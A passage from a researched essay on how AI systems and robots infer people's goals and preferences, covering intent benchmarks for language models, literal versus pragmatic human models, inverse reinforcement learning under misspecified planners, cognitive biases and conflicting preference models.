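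Language models can also attempt these problems without a separate planner. In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) tested three models on 20 problems in the same kind of grid world, with instructions that were clear, incomplete or ambiguous. Given the rules and two worked problems, GPT-4o identified the person's intent in 50 per cent of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 60 per cent and Gemma-3-27B in 5 per cent. After seven examples of step-by-step reasoning about intent, the figures rose to 85, 80 and 30 per cent. The 52 human participants averaged 80 per cent.

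The test had only 20 problems, and the gain was statistically significant for GPT-4o but not for the other two models. All three models are now old, and the kinds of mistake they made are more informative than their scores. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were asked "Can you unlock this red door?" when a blue door also stood in the way. Before they had seen the reasoning examples, they often assumed that unlocking the red door was the whole task. People made similar errors, and only 56 per cent of them understood the instruction-giver's goal on the hardest problem, where one of two red keys was locked away.

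### Habits that nobody mentions

Many instructions depend on the person's standing habits as well as her current goal, such as whether she washes an apple before cutting it. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark of 290 such preferences at three levels of abstraction. The 75 at the *action* level are about details, such as filling a cup halfway. The 135 at the *option* level are general rules, such as keeping perishable food in the fridge. The 80 at the *sequence* level are about order, such as cleaning surfaces before putting things on them. All three levels belong to a goal-directed model of the person rather than a description of her body.

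There are 5,000 test groups. In each, a model sees three unlabelled demonstrations of someone's behaviour, then gets a vague instruction in a new room and has to work out which preference applies. The main experiments cover the option and sequence levels. GPT-5.5 received the demonstrations as text, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had to interpret video. This is how often each named the right preference:

| Model | Level | With demonstrations | Without |
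|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Option | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | Sequence | 78% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Option | 63% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sequence | 52% | 14% |

Common sense helps GPT-5.5 a lot at the option level, because most people keep milk in the same place, but it helps very little in predicting whether someone tidies up before or after lunch. All the language models tested satisfied the literal instruction more than 95 per cent of the time, so they understood the request.

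Xu and colleagues also measured how many changes it would take to turn a model's plan into the correct one. At the option level, where a correct plan has about 16 steps, GPT-5.5's plans needed 6.1 changes when it planned straight from the demonstrations, 2.4 when it first put the preference into words, and only 0.1 when the researchers told it the preference. Nearly all of the difficulty was therefore in finding out what the person wanted. At the sequence level, where plans have about 36 steps, the figures were 21.9, 12.5 and 9.8 changes, so GPT-5.5 often planned badly even when it knew the preference.

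The benchmark is easier than real life because a rule-based program generated the demonstrations by following a preference chosen in advance. The simulated person never forgets to wash the apple or changes her mind. Real habits are less regular, and a real assistant would also have to remember which past occasions were relevant.

### When a simpler model of the person is safer

If people choose their words and actions to be informative, a listener who expects this can learn more from them. But some people aren't trying to be informative. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake about them does more harm. Their "literal" human simply pursues her goal, and their "pedagogic" human also tries to show a robot what the goal is. A literal robot assumes that the human is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she is pedagogic. (Even the literal robot infers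 goals, so it is not following the literal reading of an instruction.)

In their example, a robot watches someone walk and tries to learn whether it may walk on the grass. It already knows that the pavement is allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, but a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot starts out thinking there is a one-half probability that grass is allowed, then sees her take the pavement. If it assumes she is literal, it lowers that probability to a third, but if it assumes she is pedagogic, it lowers it to zero, because she would have taken the grass if she could.

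If she was teaching, the literal robot has learned too little, but its beliefs have moved in the right direction. If she was just walking, the pedagogic robot has treated an arbitrary choice as a prohibition and become certain of it.

Milli and Dragan proved that this ordering holds generally. Write U(H, R) for the payoff that a human H and a robot R share, with 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic. Then:

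U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

Each inequality takes one step to prove. The pedagogic robot R1 is by definition the best partner for the pedagogic human H1, so it does at least as well with her as the literal robot R0 does. H1 adapted her behaviour to R0, so she does at least as well with it as the literal human H0 does. R0 is by definition the best partner for H0, so replacing it with R1 cannot help. A pedagogic robot with a literal human is therefore the worst pairing, or tied for worst.

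Milli and Dragan then tested the robots on data from 60 people who had moved through a grid with coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some participants only had to score well, and others knew that a learner would study their route. The theorem predicts that the pedagogic robot should do best with people who are teaching. But the literal robot did slightly better even with them, though the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the reason is that people teach inconsistently. The pedagogic model fitted better than the literal one for only 70 per cent of those who were supposed to be teaching. But the pedagogic robot still did better in a simulation of that mixture, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody had identified.

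Predicting human behaviour better does not necessarily help a robot infer a person's goal either. Milli and Dragan constructed a case with two possible goals and three possible behaviours, one of which could come from either goal. One model predicts overall behaviour better but treats the ambiguous behaviour as equally likely to come from either goal. The other is less accurate about how often each behaviour occurs but correctly learns that the ambiguous one usually comes from the second goal, so a robot should use this model to infer someone's goal.

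Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argue that a literal robot can be dangerous too, because it can become impossible to correct. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, and each has one block left to place. The first shape needs both blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. If the person puts her block at the side, the literal robot treats this as fairly weak evidence for the first shape, because a side block also fits the second. If it initially gave the first shape a 20 per cent probability, it now gives it 33 per cent, so it still favours the second shape and puts its own block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side. Both choices lead to the second shape, so she cannot correct the robot through where she places her block.

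A robot that expects people to act informatively infers that someone who wanted the second shape would have placed her block on top. It therefore takes a block placed at the side as a clear sign that she wants the first shape, so she can now get whichever shape she wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that a single round of this reasoning is optimal in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty.

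The two results are compatible, because someone who wants the second shape and doesn't know about the signal may well put her block at the side. The pragmatic robot then builds the wrong shape, which is the mistake Milli and Dragan warned about. The pragmatic robot gives more control to people who know how it will interpret them, so it suits a regular user better than a stranger. The argument for it gets stronger if it can also see when its actions surprise someone, since she can learn the signal after one mistake.

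### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, separates what a person immediately wants from her final goals and from background standards she wouldn't think to mention. Under it, Claude should interpret the immediate request neither too literally nor too liberally. A user who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while one who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Someone who asks for help with one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs but need not fix them. Switching to a different programming language would violate a background standard.

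In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI also asks models to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its wording. A user may paste in an error message without any instruction, hoping for an explanation. When the intent is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to give a robust answer or a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking questions where appropriate. A model acting for someone whose goals are unclear should be cautious and try to limit irreversible harm.

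Anthropic's categories help an assistant work out what Maya might want: a coffee, a finished report, and a drink that isn't cold. OpenAI's advice is more useful for deciding what to do while still unsure. If the assistant guesses and brings her a tea, explaining why, she can send it back, but cancelling her evening meeting to give her more time to write would be much harder to undo. Anthropic also tells Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Both companies therefore leave the model to judge when a question is worth interrupting the user.

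### Asking, and guessing too confidently

*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models make that judgement. In its building game, one speaker, Pragmatic Pia, leaves out a colour or a number only when the listener can safely copy it from the previous structure. The other, Literal Lisa, leaves out the same amount, but copying gives the wrong answer for eight of her twelve incomplete instructions. A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 5.

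A model that asks and then builds correctly earns 5 points. A guess with probability p of being right earns 20p − 10 points on average, so asking is better whenever p is below 75 per cent. Guesses about Pia's instructions are always right, while guesses about Lisa's are right only a third of the time. A model that has learned this from the feedback should stop asking Pia questions and ask Lisa about every incomplete instruction.

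| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the three models adapted much to the speaker. GPT-5.1 hardly asked anything, and the other two questioned Pia almost as often as Lisa. But GPT-5.1 distinguished the two speakers best in another version of the game, where models rated their confidence and could not ask questions. Its ratings for incomplete instructions were 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, on a four-point scale. It could detect that a speaker was unreliable but did not use this to decide when to ask. People who asked any questions did so in 37 per cent of trials with Lisa and 28 per cent with Pia, even though they got no answers. Newer models have replaced all three and may do better.

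The assistant also has to decide when to act on its guess. As *MindZero* (2026) points out, an assistant that watches someone work and waits until it is sure of her goal has little left to help with, while one that commits early to the wrong goal can waste more of her time than it saves. Maya has three hours, so a short message asking whether tea is acceptable would barely delay her. If she had only ten minutes left, it might be better to bring the tea without asking.

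Inferring too much from an instruction is a particular risk for people with unusual preferences. GPT-5.5 identified 82 per cent of the option-level preferences in Xu and colleagues' benchmark without seeing any evidence about the person. An assistant that accurate has good reason to rely on its defaults, but they would be wrong for someone who keeps eggs in the pantry, for example. That person would have to correct the assistant repeatedly or accept its assumptions about what they want.

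Using an inferred goal to fill a gap in an instruction is also different from using it to overrule a choice. When the café is shut, the assistant cannot do what Maya asked, so it needs some idea of her goal to go any further. If it brought her tea for the sake of her sleep when the café was open, it would be using that same idea to override her request.

Lisa's case is harder because her omissions are mistakes. Grice's listener assumes that a cooperative speaker left something out for a reason, and with Pia that assumption is always right. With Lisa, Claude Opus 4.5 still chose the inferred colour or number in 92 per cent of cases where feedback suggested that the inference was likely to fail. It treated her as preferring blue blocks when she had only forgotten to say "yellow".

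## Inferring goals from behaviour when people make mistakes

People's actions can mislead an observer, just as Lisa's omissions misled Claude Opus 4.5. People buy things they had planned not to buy, set off for cafés that have closed, and start reports too late. An observer who treats each of these as a deliberate choice will infer preferences the person does not have.

Inverse reinforcement learning is a formal way to draw such inferences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that also covers a related method from economics, quotes the reasons that the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave in 2000 for studying inverse reinforcement learning. They wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to find reward functions that would lead machines to behave well. A machine could copy the behaviour it observes, but Ng and Russell argued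 that a reward function is often a much shorter description. It is also more useful to a machine whose job differs from the person's, such as an assistant that should respond to Maya's request for a coffee rather than repeat it.

### From choices to a reward function

In the Bayesian version of the method, the learner starts with a probability for each reward function R that the person might have. It multiplies this by the probability that someone with that reward function would have made each of the observed choices:

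P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Here s is the situation, or state, that the person was in, and a is the action she took. The planner supplies each P(a | s, R). Researchers often assume a Boltzmann-rational one:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, plus the reward the person can expect afterwards if she acts as well as possible. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best action. The speaker in the Rational Speech Acts model chooses her words by the same rule, with α in place of β.

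Suppose someone walks past a doughnut shop and a salad shop on five days and buys a doughnut every time. Let β be 1, and let the food she prefers be worth 1 more to her than the other. Under the formula, she has a 73 per cent chance of buying a doughnut on each walk if she prefers doughnuts, and a 27 per cent chance if she prefers salad. Each purchase multiplies the odds that she prefers doughnuts by e, about 2.72, and five purchases multiply them by e⁵, about 148. A learner that began with even odds is now 99.3 per cent sure that she prefers doughnuts.

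A third hypothesis is that she prefers salad but gives in when the shop is in sight. Its planner has an extra parameter for the strength of the temptation, which we can set so that the planner predicts she buys a doughnut on 73 per cent of her walks.

| Hypothesis | Buys a doughnut when passing the shop | Orders a doughnut the night before |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers doughnuts | 73% | 73% |
| Prefers salad | 27% | 27% |
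| Prefers salad, gives in on sight | 73% | 27% |

The five purchases fit the temptation hypothesis and a preference for doughnuts equally well, and five hundred such purchases would too. The two hypotheses predict different choices only when she orders lunch in advance. Each salad she orders the night before multiplies the odds in favour of temptation by 2.72, so three salads make temptation 20 times as likely as a preference for doughnuts.

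The learner can benefit from this only if it considers the temptation hypothesis. If it considers only the two simple preferences, five doughnuts bought on sight and five salads ordered in advance cancel out. It ends with even odds, even though the ten choices follow a clear pattern.

### Agents who give in, and agents who see it coming

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a learner that represents a possible person by what she values, what she believes about the world, how noisy her choices are, how steeply she discounts delayed rewards, and whether she foresees the effects of that discounting.

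The discounting is hyperbolic, which means that a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full worth, where k sets the steepness. This curve drops sharply at first and then flattens out, so someone's ranking of two rewards can reverse as the nearer one comes within reach. (Psychologists have observed such reversals in the laboratory.)

In the paper's example, Alice walks towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose k is 1, and a doughnut is worth 6 to her and a salad 10. She starts four steps from the doughnut shop and six from the café. At that distance she values the doughnut at 6/5 = 1.2 and the salad at 10/7 = 1.43, so she sets out for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 6, while the salad, still two steps away, is worth 10/3 = 3.3.

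Alice is a *naive* agent. She predicts her choice at the shop door using the discounting she applies at home, so she expects to walk past. Beth has the same preferences but is *sophisticated*. She predicts that choice using the discounting she will apply at the door, so she knows she would give in. If a detour reaches the café in seven steps, she values it at 10/8 = 1.25, slightly more than the doughnut, so she takes the detour.

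The learner applies this reasoning in reverse, inferring preferences from behaviour. With a doughnut worth 6, Alice would have set out for the café only if a salad was worth more than 8.4 to her, and she would have walked past the doughnut shop if the salad was worth more than 18. Her lunch of doughnuts is therefore evidence that she prefers salad. But her choices might just be very noisy, and Beth might have taken her detour because she was heading for a noodle shop on that route and did not know it had closed.

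Evans and colleagues compared the learner's explanations with people's. In one experiment, 120 participants knew that the walker had good information and had seen her choose the café before. They rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the most plausible of Beth's. In another, 71 participants had no such background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the learner's three leading explanations for each route matched theirs.

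The last experiment is the closest to the five doughnuts example. Participants saw someone eat at a doughnut chain twice and at the vegetarian café once, when she took Beth's detour. The learner put the probability that she preferred the café at 59 per cent, and 54 per cent of the 50 participants also thought she did. With a margin of error of 7 points, the participants' figure is compatible with an even split, so it is weak evidence that most people infer a preference for the café despite the doughnuts. It does show that about half of them did not simply judge her preference by where she ate more often. Agreement with human judges is also an imperfect test, because people can misread each other. Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard as a priority.

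### What a wrong planner does to the inferred reward

*Model Misspecification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) gives the example of a woman who has nine days to write a paper. She loses 1 unit of reward for doing the work, whichever day she does it, and finishing earlier is very slightly better. A rational person would write the paper on the first day or never, but she waits until the last day.

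After six days, a learner that assumes she is rational apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to her caring less about the paper than about avoiding the work. When she finally writes the paper, the learner's estimate returns to roughly where it started, because only a great deal of noise could explain the whole sequence. A second learner, which allows for hyperbolic discounting, never assigns a high probability to her not caring. During the first week, an assistant using the first learner might drop the paper from her calendar.

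A learner can also infer the wrong goals when it is mistaken about what a person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes she knew the opening hours will infer that she wanted a walk. If she keeps forgetting her password, a learner that assumes she remembers it may infer that she likes resetting it. In hospitals, the observer is often the one who lacks information. A doctor may act on something she saw at the bedside that nobody wrote down, which makes her decision look poor on the record. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's decisions optimal. If that change is small, there is reason to suspect a gap in the record before attributing strange preferences to her, although she may also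 have made a mistake.

Learners can also confuse attitudes to risk with values. Suppose a pedestrian needs a benefit worth 10 to accept a 1 per cent chance of a robot bumping into her, because she reacts to 1 per cent as if it were 5. A collision is worth −200 to her, but a learner that assumes she weighs probabilities correctly will infer −1,000. It will then be far too cautious when it has to weigh a harm that is sure to happen against something else. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) replaces that assumption with cumulative prospect theory, a model in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. When the simulated person was sensitive to risk, this learner recovered a better reward function than the standard one. Nobody has yet tried it on human subjects.

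Steinhardt and Evans explain how a wrong model of how someone plans can still predict her behaviour well. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A learner that infers she enjoys boring tasks predicts her correctly 99 per cent of the time. A learner that models her plan but gets a few details wrong could easily score lower. The first learner fails badly only when a short cut to the goal appears, because it predicts that she will ignore it.

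Steinhardt and Evans also describe a case in which better prediction would not help. Bob has smoked for years and would carry on even if a perfectly effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about his health or assumes he would relapse. The assumption that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a very wide range of circumstances, yet an assistant should probably not keep offering him cigarettes. They think we tell addiction from preference by drawing on our experience of both, which is hard to state as a formal assumption. In the doughnut example too, the advance orders show that seeing the shop changes what she chooses, but calling the salad her preference and the doughnut her lapse takes a further judgement.

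### How wrong the planner can be

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the common planners can tolerate when the learner has unlimited data. They proved that a learner which assumes perfect rationality can tolerate none. A learner that uses the Boltzmann formula will still identify the best way to behave even if the person's mistakes don't follow the formula, as long as she takes each action at least sometimes and the best one most often. The tempted doughnut buyer breaks this condition, because when she passes the shop, the action she takes most often is not the one she prefers.

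An assistant often needs to know a person's whole ranking of the options, not just the best one. If the café is shut, for example, it needs to know what Maya would like second best. Skalse and Abate proved that the Boltzmann formula is sure to recover the whole ranking even if the value of β is wrong, but not if anything else in the formula is. A wrong β just rescales the inferred rewards, because β and the rewards appear in the formula only as a product. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that if the person's true β is twice the assumed one, every inferred reward will be twice its true size. Maya's ranking stays the same, but the rescaling could mislead an assistant that has to weigh her wants against a colleague's.

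Neither result protects a learner that has the wrong discount rate or a wrong picture of how actions lead to outcomes. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that a nearly correct value for either does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking, contrary to what they expected in 2022. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where the functions rank all ways of behaving identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. If the learner's discount rate is wrong by any amount, its error cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

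Very different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Suppose we add 990 points to someone's reward function for entering a shop and subtract 1,000 for leaving it one step later. If she counts each step's reward at 99 per cent of the previous step's, a visit adds 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0. She behaves as before, so watching her cannot reveal whether those terms are there. But if she counts each step at 98 per cent, a visit adds 990 − 980 = 10, and the altered reward function describes a person with an extra reason to go in. A learner that wrongly assumes 99 per cent would still treat the two reward functions as interchangeable.

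Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for small errors in the observed behaviour. With β = 1, someone who values a doughnut 0.001 more than a salad buys the doughnut 50.025 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference buys it 49.975 per cent of the time. A learner would need to observe millions of purchases to tell them apart, even though their preferences are at distance 1. Confusing the two people hardly matters here, because neither cares much which food she eats.

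These theorems concern worst cases. They show that a nearly correct planner does not guarantee nearly correct inferred preferences, but they do not show that inverse reinforcement learning usually fails. A learner that favoured simple reward functions would tend not to add a bonus of 990 and a penalty of 1,000. Skalse and Abate accept that narrowing the set of possible reward functions might avoid some of their results, but whoever narrows it must be sure not to exclude the true one.

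### Learning the planner from data

If every assumed planner is wrong, the learner might try to infer the planner as well. It cannot do this from behaviour alone, because Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is free to vary. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested how little extra information would be enough.

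The researchers simulated twelve kinds of people moving around small grids, using six ways of planning, each with and without random noise. The six were optimal planners, naive discounters, sophisticated discounters, people who saw only nearby rewards, and people who overestimated or underestimated their chance of slipping. The learner used a neural network as its planner. In one method, the researchers gave it the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 grids, so that it could learn how the person planned before inferring the remaining rewards. In the other, they first trained the network to plan optimally, then let the learner adjust the planner and the rewards together. They scored each method by how much true reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards.

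| Planner used by the learner | All twelve kinds | Naive discounter, no noise | Naive discounter, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumed optimal | 67.0% | 86.4% | 52.8% |
| Network, assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| Network, learned with some rewards known | 89.5% | 91.1% | 98.5% |
| Network, learned from an optimal start | 86.4% | 87.5% | 75.8% |
| Exact calculation, assumed optimal | 71.9% | 96.1% | 47.7% |

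On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. Without the optimal start, the score for adjusting both together fell to 2.6 per cent, as the 2018 proof would suggest. Shah and colleagues were still disappointed, because replacing the network with an exact calculation helped more than learning the bias did. Without noise, this was true for all six kinds of people. With noise, the exact calculation's score fell as low as 8.7 per cent, so whether it is better depends on how erratic people are.

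Recent work mostly builds in one known human limitation and estimates its strength. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, assumed that people look only a limited number of steps ahead, and that this number varies with the situation. They trained several planners that share one reward function but look different distances ahead, then fitted a component that sets each planner's weight in each state. The share of actions predicted correctly rose from 54.9 to 64.7 per cent for 52 people crossing a simulated road, and from 62.9 to 71.8 per cent for 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway.

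The better planner improved predictions, but the reward function inferred with it was consistent with the one that the standard method had found. Nobody knows these people's true reward functions, so the study cannot show whether both methods got them right.

In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) took a driver's goals as given and instead inferred what she overlooks. A driver who crosses a patch of ice may not mind the risk, or may not have taken the ice into account. In tests on 1,000 simulated drivers, the method measured a tendency to ignore traffic cones fairly well, but was worse at measuring a tendency to ignore parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so serious that even drivers with that tendency usually pay attention, so they rarely show it.

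People's planners also change as they learn. Somebody new to films may watch ten genres before finding out that she likes thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) proved that what an observer can infer depends on how she learns. If the observer knows only that her average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, he can find her favourite by assuming that she likes best whatever she chose last, but he cannot in general work out how much she likes everything else. If she chooses by the Boltzmann formula and her estimates of her own tastes steadily improve, he can also recover those amounts from how often she picks each option.

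Developers who train language models on people's judgements of competing answers face the same problem, since they have to assume how judgements relate to preferences. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes using a lower β for judgements that a cognitive bias has probably affected. In the doughnut example, if β is set to 0.1 whenever the shop is in sight, five purchases favour a preference for doughnuts by only 1.6 to 1, instead of 148 to 1. Two salads ordered in advance, at the usual β of 1, would then make the odds 4.5 to 1 in favour of salad. This method doesn't require a theory of temptation, but someone has to specify when choices are less reliable.

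An advantage of testing language models rather than people is that researchers can tell a model what to value and compare that with what they infer. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave models 24 different sets of priorities and had them play three games that pit personal gain against the common good. They estimated preferences together with short-sightedness, habit and occasional lapses. The inferred priorities broadly matched the instructions, with some exceptions. A fit from one game helped predict play in the others, while preferences measured with standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not reliably do so. The instructions are only a rough check on the inferred priorities, since a model may not adopt the priorities it is given.

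### When mistakes are informative

A learner that understands someone's mistakes can sometimes learn more from them than from good decisions. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, gives the example of a person who must pass a dangerous hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her behaviour doesn't show which one that is, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for the one she likes more.

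Random slips also help. If someone buys a doughnut on 73 per cent of her walks and β is known, a learner can calculate how much more she values it than a salad. If she bought one every time, the learner could infer only that she values it more. For this reason, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* excludes people who never slip from its guarantees. In both cases, the mistakes help only if the learner uses the right model of how the person plans. A learner that assumed the optimist was rational would infer that she wasn't worried about the hole.

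### Inferring values from other values

Even with a perfect planner, behaviour shows only a small part of what a person cares about. De Font-Reaulx (2025) points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that he would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had to run away from one. We can be just as sure that Emmanuel Macron's cousin would hate it, although most of us have never observed this cousin. He calls the task of predicting such values from a limited sample the value generalization problem.

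His solution is to infer values from other values, in the way that inverse reinforcement learning infers them from actions. The cousin presumably values his health, and a scorpion threatens it. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every outcome x that o affects

where r(o) is what o is worth for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is the expected value of how x turns out if o happens, minus the expected value if o doesn't, using the person's own beliefs about the chances.

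His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose flu is worth −100 to her, and she believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 to 4 per cent. The impact is −4 − (−10) = 6. If the injection is worth −2, being vaccinated is worth 4. If she learned that she was already immune, the impact would vanish and she would skip the injection. Conversely, an observer who saw her get the vaccine, and knew how much she disliked needles, could work out that flu must be worse than about −33 to her, and could then predict that she will avoid a colleague who is coughing.

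De Font-Reaulx argues that standard methods miss this because they might conclude that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, the confusion of means with ends described earlier. The warning is fair for a learner that observes only the injection, but less so for inverse reinforcement learning in general, because Q(s, a) already includes the later rewards that an action leads to. A learner that represents flu and models how vaccines affect it can attribute Miriam's choice to the flu. The proposal adds a way to extend her values to outcomes that no observed choice has involved, by recording why she values things as well as how much.

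He also concludes that human values are less complex than alignment researchers tend to assume. The formula supports this for values that people derive from other values. But it doesn't show how many outcomes have an r of their own, and these r values still have to be inferred from behaviour, conversation or general knowledge about people. He doubts that statistics about other people could supply them, especially for events without precedent. For ordinary matters, such statistics are more informative than he suggests, as GPT-5.5's unaided guesses about household habits showed in Xu and colleagues' benchmark.

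The formula is useful to Maya's assistant, which has never seen her choose between coffee and tea. Suppose finishing the report is worth 100 to her and sleeping well is worth 40. Coffee raises her chance of finishing by 20 percentage points, lowers her chance of sleeping well by 30 points, and has a taste worth 3 to her, so its value is 20 − 12 + 3 = 11. Tea raises her chance of finishing by 15 points, lowers her chance of sleeping well by 10 points, and has a taste worth 1 to her, so its value is 15 − 4 + 1 = 12.

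Those figures use the drinks' real effects. If Maya wrongly believes that neither drink will keep her awake, then by her own estimate coffee is worth 23 and tea 16. De Font-Reaulx's formula uses her beliefs, so it selects coffee. He raises the same difficulty about a person who smokes because they think it is harmless, and leaves open whether an AI system should serve what such a person wants or what they would want if they knew the facts.

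## How models of one person's goals conflict between contexts

Even if Maya knew exactly how coffee and tea would affect her, her opinion of the coffee could depend on the hour. At 3 p.m. she orders a coffee and looks forward to it. At midnight, lying awake, she tells the assistant it was a bad idea. At 3 p.m. the next day she orders another. The assistant could learn something about this disagreement by asking her at midnight whether she would make the same choice again.

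She might say yes, because the report mattered more. Then she has made a *trade-off*, and one model of her goals fits both times. In the earlier figures, coffee was worth 20 for its effect on the report and 3 for its taste, minus 12 for the lost sleep. At midnight she is losing that sleep, and people can resent a loss even when they would make the same choice again.

She might instead say that she cared about the report then and cares about sleep now, which would mean her preference has *changed over time*. If a good night's sleep was worth 40 to her in the afternoon and is worth 80 at midnight, the value of the same coffee falls from 11 to 20 − 24 + 3 = −1. A model that includes the time of day describes her correctly at both hours. We still have to decide whether her afternoon or midnight weights should count, since she drinks the coffee in the afternoon and lies awake at midnight.

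Or she might say that she never really wanted the coffee and only gave in to habit. The next afternoon she puts that down to tiredness and says that of course she wants one. A model built from her afternoons predicts what she orders and how far she will walk for it. A model built from her nights predicts that she will add decaf to the weekly shop, and classes the afternoon orders as lapses. Both models predict well, but they conflict over what she wants at 3 p.m., and a longer record of the same afternoons and nights would not resolve this.

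### Bacon, dancing and sugar

In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of posts on value learning, Steiner argues that conflicts of this last kind are nearly unavoidable. His easiest example is a person who wants bacon and also wants to stay slim. Both desires help predict what he eats, and one model can include both, along with the rate at which he trades one for the other. An observer could estimate that rate by watching him eat enough breakfasts.

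In his other, harder example, Steiner says that he likes dancing and that he likes tasting sugar. The first statement uses a model that divides his day into activities, such as taking the bus or playing computer games. The second uses a model of brief sensations, such as the feel of sandpaper or of stretching his back. Neither model includes the other's options, so they conflict only when a plan affects both kinds of option, such as a plan never to go dancing again so that he can stay at home and eat sugar continually. This plan scores very highly in the model of sensations, but Steiner finds it obvious that he shouldn't live that way.

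He admits that the boundary is blurry. His verdict on the life of sugar could come from weighing one model's preferences against the other's, or it could be a single preference in a larger model that covers both evenings and sensations. Building a larger model can therefore turn a conflict between models into a trade-off. But the larger model needs an exchange rate between an evening of dancing and a minute of sweetness, and if he has never had to choose between them, it may be impossible to infer one from his behaviour.

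Steiner doesn't think any one description contains a person's true values, so he has no final model to appeal to when two descriptions conflict. Someone with a single utility function over everything would have no such conflicts. People can't model the whole world in their heads, so they rely on simple rules that work well in familiar situations but sometimes conflict with each other. When models that usually agree about someone's preferences disagree completely, Steiner considers the situation outside the preferences' domain of validity.

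### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Psychologists can produce a conflict between two models of one person's goals in under two hours, using only gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed students pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the "P bet" gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The "$ bet" gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Each is worth about $3.95 on average.

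In the first experiment, 173 students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. If choices and prices both express how much people want a bet, they should put the higher price on the bet they pick. But 127 of the students put a higher price on the $ bet in every pair where they had picked the P bet. Across six pairs, students picked the P bet and priced the $ bet higher 42.5 per cent of the time, and did the opposite 3.1 per cent of the time. They also rated the strength of each preference from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and the choices they later contradicted had an average rating of 3.1, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

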